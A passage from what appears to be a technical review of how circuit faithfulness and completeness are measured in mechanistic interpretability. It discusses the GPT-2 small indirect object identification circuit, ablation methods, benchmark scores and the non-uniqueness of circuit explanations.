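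Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Removing any one head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. With the other three S-inhibition heads ablated, removing the last one could lower the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Removing either of two backup heads lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had ablated the name movers and the negative heads.

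Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup heads, no negative heads and fewer duplicate token and induction heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, and the full circuit's was 0.46. They call the two comparable, but taken literally the naive circuit is more faithful. Its gap is probably smaller because its omissions offset each other. Ablating the two negative heads in the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's own, while leaving out backup heads lowers it. On the easier completeness tests, which used random subsets and whole groups of heads, the naive circuit did worse than the full one. Under the greedy search, both did about equally badly.

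None of the three scores tests the roles in the table. F(C) would be the same if somebody swapped the labels "induction" and "name mover". The evidence for the labels comes from other experiments. For instance, Wang and colleagues simulated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also fed in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, to find out what these heads report. The resulting logit difference was roughly

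2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where "position" is 1 if the heads report the right place for the repeated name and −1 if the places are swapped, and "name" is 1, 0 or −1 for the right name, an unrelated one or the other one. The heads therefore steer the name movers mainly by where the repeated name stood. We could not have learned this from any value of F(C). The researchers also listed checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they had skipped for lack of time, so some labels are better supported than others.

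### From erased words to ablated heads

Circuit faithfulness corresponds to the classical sufficiency score, with the circuit in place of the highlighted words. The classical comprehensiveness score corresponds to how far the logit difference falls when we ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. The completeness criterion includes both tests, the first when K is empty and the second when K is the whole circuit.

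| Classical score | Circuit counterpart | Case of the completeness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | F(M) − F(C) | K is empty: compare C with M |
| Comprehensiveness | F(M) − F(M \ C) | K is all of C: compare M \ C with a model that has every head ablated |
| None | F(C \ K) − F(M \ K) | K is any other part of C |

In the example with two routes, the counterpart of comprehensiveness would have revealed the problem, because ablating route 1 leaves the model at 4. But it would miss the problem if the model needed a shared first step and at least one of the routes, and the circuit consisted of that step and route 1. The circuit alone would give 4, like the model, and ablating the circuit in the model would give 0, because route 2 is useless without the shared step. Both counterparts of the classical scores would be perfect even though the circuit omits route 2. Only an intermediate K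 would reveal the omission, because with route 1 ablated, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 4. Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads serve as a shared step for the name movers.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the classical terms "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" to circuits that represent whether a noun refers to something alive. In all four models it examines, ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections brought circuit faithfulness below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the behaviour is intact. But the circuits that could sustain the behaviour by themselves were often large. The two results are compatible because a behaviour can depend on many parts and fail when only a few are removed. A short list of parts whose removal breaks a behaviour is therefore not enough to explain how the model produces it.

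### What the word has come to mean

Research on circuits has replaced Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, "reflects the reasoning", with "preserves the output under ablation". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adopt the new definition explicitly and argue that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit instead of the full model. If the circuit behaves differently from the model, what we learn from it may not be true of the model. In their experiments on six tasks in GPT-2 small, two search methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with those from slower causal experiments, but one method's circuits preserved the output better on several tasks. Overlap with a known circuit therefore doesn't establish that a new circuit is faithful, which has to be tested by running it.

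The new definition has the advantage that researchers can run the explanation. A circuit produces logits by itself, whereas somebody has to interpret a set of highlighted words before it yields a prediction. No person or LLM simulator takes part in the scoring, so being convincing does not raise a circuit's score. Being understandable does not raise it either, because the same formula applies whether the circuit has 26 heads or several thousand.

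Running the circuit also fits the more defensible of Jacovi and Goldberg's two kinds of test, the kind that can refute an explanation by its outputs. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, as the two sorting programs of Lyu and colleagues show, but it is stronger evidence for a circuit than for an unrelated program. The circuit consists of the model's own parts with their trained weights, so it can't be an entirely unrelated method that happens to give the same answers. But these parts may behave differently when the rest of the model is removed. Backup name movers do this, and a circuit that contains such heads may produce the right output through a process that the intact model hardly uses.

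Another problem with the logit difference is that it depends on which answer is right, so it brings back the gold labels that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. This does little harm in indirect object identification, because GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name. But on a task where the model often fails, an average logit difference wouldn't show whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. The logit difference also ignores every token except the two names. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, and a circuit could distribute the remaining probability quite differently without changing its score.

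One alternative is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the circuit's output with the model's over the whole vocabulary and needs no right answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use it together with task accuracy because some researchers object that it gives too much weight to irrelevant tokens. The logit difference remains common. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose it for *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, while conceding that no measure is perfect and that the choice partly defines the task. The benchmark covers only combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on it. This threshold means that the model's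 answers usually match the right ones, but also that the benchmark rarely tests explanations of mistakes.

### Circuits that outdo the model

A circuit can do better than the model it comes from, because models contain parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes another case in models with three to four billion parameters, which learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with invented words. About two dozen heads suppress whichever label came last. Removing them nearly triples the model's preference for the right label, but also leaves the model biased towards the latest one. Someone who wants to know which parts help would leave these heads out of the circuit, but explaining how the model works requires including them.

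Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both aims, and they split it into two scores. Both start from the same normalised formula, where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit that recovers nothing has f = 0, and one that matches the model has f = 1. A circuit-finding method can usually produce circuits of any size, so the benchmark plots a curve of f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

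Suppose we measure circuits from two methods at four sizes and join the points with straight lines. The first method finds circuits that match the model. The second finds a circuit whose logit difference is twice the model's, because it leaves out the parts that lower the logit difference.

| Method | f at 0% | f at 20% | f at 60% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
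| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The second method scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. CMD equals 1 − CPR as long as a curve never rises above 1, so the two scores can rank circuits differently only when at least one circuit outperforms the model. CMD is much closer to faithfulness in the older sense, because describing a better model than the real one does not make an explanation more accurate.

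For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Arad and colleagues report that one method in the competition achieved a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. A single series of circuits could not achieve both, because a CMD that low means the curve stays close to 1, which would make the CPR about 1. The method must therefore have supplied different circuits for the two scores. Hanna and colleagues mention that connections can be chosen either by the size of their effect or by how much they help. Choosing by size keeps connections with a strong negative effect, while choosing by how much they help discards those connections to improve performance.

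Even when overshoot is excluded, a score based on area gives a lot of weight to large circuits. The step from 50% to 51% of the components counts as much as the step from 1% to 2%, although almost any method recovers the behaviour once it keeps half of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two curves from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one, the smallest circuits already recover the behaviour, while the other stays at zero until about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The late curve scores higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and does slightly better on CMD. When the researchers averaged over circuit size on a logarithmic scale and gave no credit above 1, the early curve scored 0.76 and the late one 0.59. An explanation should be small enough to study, so the logarithmic average seems the more sensible summary.

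### Objections to the completeness test

Niels and Iván, who analysed the three criteria during a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, object that completeness contains faithfulness. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, so every unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. They would prefer criteria that measure separate things. They are right about the overlap, but it does little harm if researchers report both numbers. A gap of 0.46 for the whole circuit and 3.09 for the worst subset indicates a problem that the first gap doesn't account for.

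Their other objection concerns components that cancel out. Suppose component A performs the task perfectly, and two other components always output +1 and −1. A circuit of A and the +1 component gives the wrong output, so it is unfaithful and therefore incomplete. Removing the +1 component makes it complete, which is odd because an incomplete circuit should need more components, not fewer. The circuit with all three components passes every test, including minimality, because removing either constant alone ruins the output. But A alone also passes, and if we count the two constants as a single component, the larger circuit is no longer minimal. The example relies on zero ablation, since mean ablation would replace each constant with itself. The problem with minimality is more general, because a test that removes one component at a time can miss a group that could be removed together, and the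 result can depend on how finely we divide the model.

Chen and colleagues analyse why searches produce incomplete circuits. They use three kinds of gate to describe how several components feed a later one. At an AND gate, the later component works only if all the inputs are present. At an OR gate, any one input is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input contributes its share. They then compare two kinds of search. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces activations with those from an altered prompt, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores normal activations, to see what brings the behaviour back.

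The model with two routes is an OR gate. Noising one route has no effect, because the other still delivers a logit difference of 4. A method that noises each route separately will therefore score both as unimportant. A method that removes parts one at a time will drop the first route it tests and keep the second, so its result depends on the search order. Denoising finds both routes, since restoring either raises the difference from 0 to 4. The reverse is true of AND gates, where noising any input breaks the behaviour but restoring only one has no effect. Noising and denoising both find ADDER gates.

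The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. Most searches use noising and aim for small circuits, so they leave out backup routes. Chen and colleagues searched with both noising and denoising and combined the results. In GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification and two other tasks, removing the combined circuits hurt the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the combined circuits were about as faithful. In the indirect object circuit, AND gates joined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of name movers and their backups.

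These labels can be wrong. The method labels a connection as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and as part of an AND gate if only noising does. If one search returns many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabeled, so the researchers kept the two circuits about equal in size. They also acknowledge that their scheme can't identify more complicated relations, such as a component that responds to either of two inputs but not both.

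### Completeness as collapse

Chen and colleagues did not measure completeness with subsets of the circuit. They removed the whole circuit and checked how badly the model then did, on the grounds that a sample of subsets can be unreliable. This has become a common approach. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, look for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They define completeness as

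(F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where 0 is best and means that nothing of the behaviour survives without the circuit. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness by these measures.

A circuit can do well on faithfulness even if removing it doesn't fully remove the model's answer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories so that few neurons are active at a time. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons retains 95% of that probability on its own. Setting those neurons to zero leaves 20% of the original probability, so other neurons must also support the answer.

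Papers can even score completeness on opposite scales. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines 75 circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. The paper reports a completeness of 0.998 for those six. A value near 1 is good on this scale but would be a complete failure on the one used by Arora, Wu and colleagues. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), classifies the effects of removing or isolating a circuit as "causal validity" and uses "completeness" for how much of the behaviour or of the activations an explanation accounts for.

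| Work | What "completeness" measures | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap between circuit and model after ablating the same subset of the circuit in both | 0 for every subset |
| Chen and colleagues | Change in output or accuracy after removing the circuit | Large |
| Arora, Wu and colleagues | Share of the logit difference left after removing the circuit | 0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Share of the answer's probability left after removing the circuit | 0 |
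| Barez and colleagues | Performance recovered by a reconstruction of the activations | 1 |
| | Share of prompts on which the identified parts have a real effect | 1 |
| | Variance of the activations left unexplained | 0 |

Testing for collapse takes much less computation than testing every subset, but it is a weaker requirement. The circuit with a shared step and one of two routes would get a perfect score on Arora, Wu and colleagues' formula, even though it omits the other route. Collapse may also provide little information about the task, since a model will fail at indirect object identification if we remove heads that it needs for almost everything. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating random sets with the same number of components for comparison, and measuring the damage to other behaviours.

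Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the second comparison. They call the loss on the target task from removing a circuit "kill", and subtract the average loss on other tasks to get "net". In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, one search method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative for three of the five. For those three, removing its circuits harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were supposed to explain.

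## How much does the score depend on the ablation and the prompts?

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect object circuit comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ran it in other reasonable ways and got very different scores. They list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six the same way.

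### Six choices

A researcher first chooses the granularity, meaning whether to divide the model into layers, attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or features. The next choice is whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths. Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another. A researcher can also ablate single paths from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

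The third choice is the replacement value, such as zero or a mean. The fourth is whether to distinguish between positions in the text. A circuit may specify the tokens at which each head acts, and a test can follow that specification or treat a head the same way at every token.

The last two choices, direction and set, determine what counts as a good result. Direction is whether the experiment ablates on a normal prompt (noising) or restores on an altered one (denoising). Set is whether it does this to the circuit or to its complement, which is everything outside the circuit.

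| Prompt | Intervention | Set | What should happen if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ablate | Circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Altered | Restore | Circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Normal | Ablate | Complement | The behaviour survives |
| Altered | Restore | Complement | The behaviour stays absent |

Two of these tests measure whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating everything outside the circuit on a normal prompt is the stricter test, because the information that distinguishes this prompt from the altered one can reach the output only through the circuit. If the researcher instead restores the circuit on an altered prompt, that information can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

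### What zero, mean and resample ablation remove and keep

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including information that is the same for every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over a set of prompts, so it removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation replaces the value with the component's value on one other prompt, so it keeps what the two prompts have in common and replaces the rest with information about the other prompt. The table shows how this applies to indirect object identification, where the replacements come from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names.

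| Ablation | Removes | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mean | Which names occur and which one is repeated | The grammar, and the fact that a name comes next | A blend of many names |
| Resample | Which names occur and which one is repeated | The grammar, and the fact that a name comes next | The names in one other sentence |

The information that an ablation adds can change the score a lot. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays, in an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they resampled the whole model from a prompt about a player of another sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations favored a wrong answer. The isolated circuit also scored 0%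 with resampling, although it did far better with mean ablation. This does not refute the circuit's discoverers, who were only trying to locate where the model recalls the sport.

Miller and colleagues also described their results in a forum post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. One commenter on the post regards mean and resample ablation as shortcuts to the same quantity. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit has activations x and the rest of the model has activations y. The commenter's quantity of interest is the average of f(x, y) over many values of y. Mean ablation computes f(x, average y), and resampling computes f(x, y) for a single y. All three can differ because transformers are not linear. Suppose y is 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later component outputs y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Mean ablation then gives 0, a single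 resample gives 2 or 0, and the average over resamples is 1.

The effect of zero ablation also depends on the kind of unit ablated. Zero is an arbitrary value for a head or a neuron, but Hanna and Mueller (2024) argue in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that it is principled for features, because a feature in the dictionaries they use is active only when it moves part of the activation away from its mean. Setting features to zero is therefore closer to mean ablation than setting a whole head to zero is.

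### The indirect object circuit re-scored

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular tokens, but they tested it by ablating nodes, which left all the connections among the circuit's heads in place. The previous token heads could therefore pass information directly to the name movers, a connection the circuit does not include. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, and varied several other details.

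| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Much higher, close to 150% |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, but not significantly so for edges |
| Every token position instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| More prompts in the mean | Higher |
| "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |

A score near 150% is worse than 87%, because the circuit then favours the right name about 1.5 times as strongly as the model does. The 150% figure is also more relevant, since the edge test matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

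More surprisingly, the score also depends on the number of prompts in the mean. According to the forum post, a mean over only about four prompts reproduced the 87%, and larger sets gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Scores also varied widely between prompts in the same test. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored above 10,000%. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

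Miller and colleagues found similar problems with a circuit that completes Python function documentation in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. Under edge ablation, the circuit scored much higher with mean activations as replacements than with resampled ones. Restricting the heads to the token positions in the circuit's description sharply lowered the score, so the heads seem to matter at other positions too.

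### Averaging before or after dividing

Some of the difference between scores is pure arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. There are two ways to turn this into a percentage:

ratio of averages: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

average of ratios: (3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The indirect object circuit falls slightly short of the model when scored by the ratio of averages, which Wang and colleagues used, and far exceeds it when scored by the average of ratios, which Miller and colleagues consider more natural. The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference. The average of ratios counts every prompt equally, so a prompt on which the model is almost undecided can dominate the result.

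Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, defend the ratio of averages. They point out that most searches rank edges by their average effect over all prompts, so the circuit is built to explain the model's total behaviour. They also traced the extreme scores to small denominators. In an experiment on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each prompt. On one prompt, the circuit's error was about 20 times as large as the effect it was supposed to reproduce. Such extreme scores occurred mostly on prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero, and the error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. Wu and colleagues therefore call this variation largely benign.

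That seems right about the 10,000% scores, but a small error can still matter when the model scores the answers almost equally, because it can change which one scores higher. The ratio of averages also lets errors cancel. In the example, the circuit is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second. The net error is 0.5 out of 4.5, or 11%, while the errors without their signs add up to 1.5 out of 4.5, or 33%. The 33% is probably the best single summary here, because it doesn't become huge when the answers score almost equally on one prompt, and it counts errors in both directions.

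An average of ratios can convey little by itself, as results from Hanna and Mueller show. They studied sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" could be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. A circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m, a small open model, had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that its logit difference was 3.48 times the model's when both were measured from a baseline with all features ablated. That is 248% higher, although they describe it as "over 300% higher". For another type of sentence, a circuit of 155 features scored 0.20.

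The score of 3.48 is further from 1 than 0.20 is, so it does not mean that the circuit is very faithful. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably lacks many of the features that favour the first reading, "signed the bill". When they included weaker features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. A few unusual sentences could also have raised the score. There were 24 sentences of this type, and if 23 had scored exactly 1 and the last about 60.5, the average would be 3.48.

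Hanna and Mueller had better evidence for the roles of particular features than for the whole mechanism, which they did not claim to have found. They reversed the model's preference between the readings by turning up the features that detect subjects, turning off those that detect objects, and changing those that mark the end of a clause. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

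### A model with two correct circuits

If every behaviour had one true circuit, we could treat these differences as measurement error and look for the most accurate test. Miller and colleagues checked whether there is one true circuit in a tiny transformer called X-Proportion. Its weights come from a compiler instead of training, so we know exactly what program it runs. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

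The model has two layers, and it uses only the first MLP layer and the second attention head. An edge runs directly from the input to that head, which uses it only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input of the same length, so resample ablation replaces them with an identical copy. The model still works, and a circuit without the edge is correct under this test. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so a circuit has to include the edge to be correct under that test.

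This had already caused confusion in an earlier study, which used zero ablation to decide which edges belonged to the true circuit and then judged three search methods that relied on resampling. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work with edges. All three then recovered it perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second compiled model, so the earlier scores partly reflected the mismatch between the two ablations.

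Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit must perform. For indirect object identification, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that expectation, so it tests only how the model chooses between names.

One commenter on the forum post replied that any clear enough question has a correct ablation. For example, zero ablation is right for someone who wants to know how to reproduce the behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed and said this was what they had meant. They also accepted that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the researcher names the set of prompts, since a mean over ordinary web text would work about as well as zero ablation. So the score is still worth reporting if the claim is exact, such as that the 26 heads preserve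 87% of the preference for the right name, given what all sentences of this form have in common.

This reply is convincing for zero ablation and mean ablation, which measure different things, but it does not cover everything in the re-scoring. The edge test was the right one for a circuit of edges, so the gap between 87% and 150% reflects a mismatch between the claim and the test. The difference between taking the mean over four prompts and over a hundred looks like sampling noise. Choosing between mean and resample ablation over the same sentences is harder, because both keep the same constant information but give different scores. Miller and colleagues say it is often unclear which is better. Averaging the output over many resamples would avoid the choice but takes more computation.

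### Other versions of the prompt

The prompts define the task as much as the ablation does, and most studies generate their prompts from a few templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to template, and they overlapped a lot within each group but almost not at all between groups.

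In one case, they took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, and the prompt's own circuit gave them 0.07 more. The circuit from the first prompt gave the wrong forms 0.22 more probability than the right ones.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and looked for a circuit on each variant in up to three models. They then ran each circuit on related variants and compared it with the circuits found on those variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits transferred with no more loss than sampling noise could explain.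 In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

The largest losses they describe come from a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the object in one of them. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. Among the other tasks, both circuits transferred in all 9 pairs for continuing a repeated sequence, but in only 3 of 21 for indirect object identification.

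For most tasks, a faithfulness score applies only to the kinds of prompt on which researchers measured it. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there are unlimited possible prompt templates. The results on the repeated sequences suggest that this is too pessimistic for some simple behaviours.

Adding more kinds of prompt to the set does not solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box questions in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition-only circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the box-only circuit. The addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit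 and 55% only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit was largely two mechanisms joined together, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, their method largely separated the two. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

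### More edges can lower the score on a single prompt

Even for a single prompt, where variety among prompts is not a problem, adding edges to a circuit can make its score much worse. For one sentence about subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges came within 27% of the model's effect. With more edges, the error rose to about 80 times the effect.

For example, suppose a model's logit difference of 0.5 is the sum of contributions from three edges, which are 0.5, 3 and −3. A circuit with only the first edge scores 100%, adding the second raises the score to 700%, and adding the third brings it back to 100%. The first circuit has the right output even though it omits the two largest contributions.

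Wu and colleagues explain the effect by treating a circuit as a function of its input, which one prompt compares with the model at only a single point. A poor circuit may match the model there by chance, while a larger circuit that is closer to the model overall may not. They recommend giving each circuit the worst score found among circuits of at least its size. Scores averaged over many prompts improve more steadily as edges are added, but the average can hide several mechanisms.

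### No standard ablation since MIB

The benchmark MIB came closest to setting a standard. Mueller and colleagues accept that the altered prompt largely defines the task, so they specify which altered prompt goes with each test prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, for example, the altered prompt has different answer symbols or lists the answers in a different order. In every evaluation, they replace activations with those from the altered prompt. This makes the entries in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe comparable.

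Outside the benchmark, researchers still choose their own ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses activations resampled from a matched altered prompt, to avoid the unfamiliar states that zeros can produce. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also uses resampling, but treats the result as an upper bound on what the circuit can do alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main results and mean ablation as a check.

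Arora, Wu and colleagues use mean ablation and the ratio of averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses mean ablation and reports that it gives much more complete circuits than patching in activations from other prompts. It acknowledges the objections that mean ablation can put the model in an unusual state, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model needs. A commenter on the forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* adds that in a large graph, choosing which nodes to zero-ablate or mean-ablate can produce almost any output, since their effects can cancel. The commenter suggests ablating at random instead of removing everything at once.

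Scores from two studies may not be comparable even if both use mean ablation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the baseline ablates every attention head and MLP neuron, while the test of the circuit leaves all the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0.

Comparing several ablations can reveal a misleading score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeats its tests with zero ablation and finds that faithfulness varies more than with mean ablation. In one three-billion-parameter model, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero", rather than the proposed circuit, had the highest faithfulness for several languages. But removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests the high score may reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that interfere with the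 answer.

Some conclusions hold under every replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small to find the backups in the indirect object circuit, and scores each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with means. The paper's own method, which accounts for how heads compensate for one another, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also compares interventions, measuring the effects of fixed sets of heads under removal and two directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit is right for every ablation.

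## Does a high faithfulness score single out one explanation?

Different circuits in the same model can all get a perfect faithfulness score. Statisticians would ask whether the explanation is identifiable, meaning whether the evidence and criteria single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

### A model with two copies of its input

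The model's input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of the two is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either part alone would be enough to produce it.

A circuit here is a subset of A and B, and we test it by holding everything outside it at 0. The table shows the output on the two ordinary inputs, then the output for X = 0 when the researcher forces one part to 1. Forcing a part outside the circuit does not change the output, because the test keeps that part at 0.

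| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the model perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole model, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

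Forcing one part at a time to 1 resolves this. With A forced to 1, the model outputs 1 but {B} outputs 0. With B forced to 1, the model again outputs 1 but {A} outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the model in every column. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would also select {A, B}.

Identifiability therefore depends on the model and, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, on which questions the researcher asks, which explanations are allowed as candidates, and how the researcher measures error. If at least one candidate answers every question exactly, adding questions can rule out perfect candidates but cannot create new ones. A researcher who has looked only at ordinary outputs should report that either part suffices, instead of picking one. In this model it is obvious which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup route may operate only on some inputs, and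 nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would expose it.

The problem does not depend on the symmetry of the example. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions (logical rules such as "A or B") and enumerated all the candidate explanations. They tried both usual approaches, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither gave a unique explanation. A network could contain several circuits with no error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the internal states of one network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Many incompatible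 circuits remained even when the researchers required both faithfulness and minimality.

A real language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate. GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 edges between its components, and any subset of them is a candidate. Researchers have therefore compared samples of circuits.

### One task analysed in thousands of ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of the search and checked whether the conclusion changed. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written something incompatible.

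The study used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. It varied seven choices:

- the objective that guides the search
- the type of ablation
- the altered prompts
- the metric for evaluating a circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the format of the prompts
- the random seed, which decides which prompts are sampled

Every option came from a published implementation. One of the search objectives crashed on this task, leaving 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the remaining 7,561 produced a circuit.

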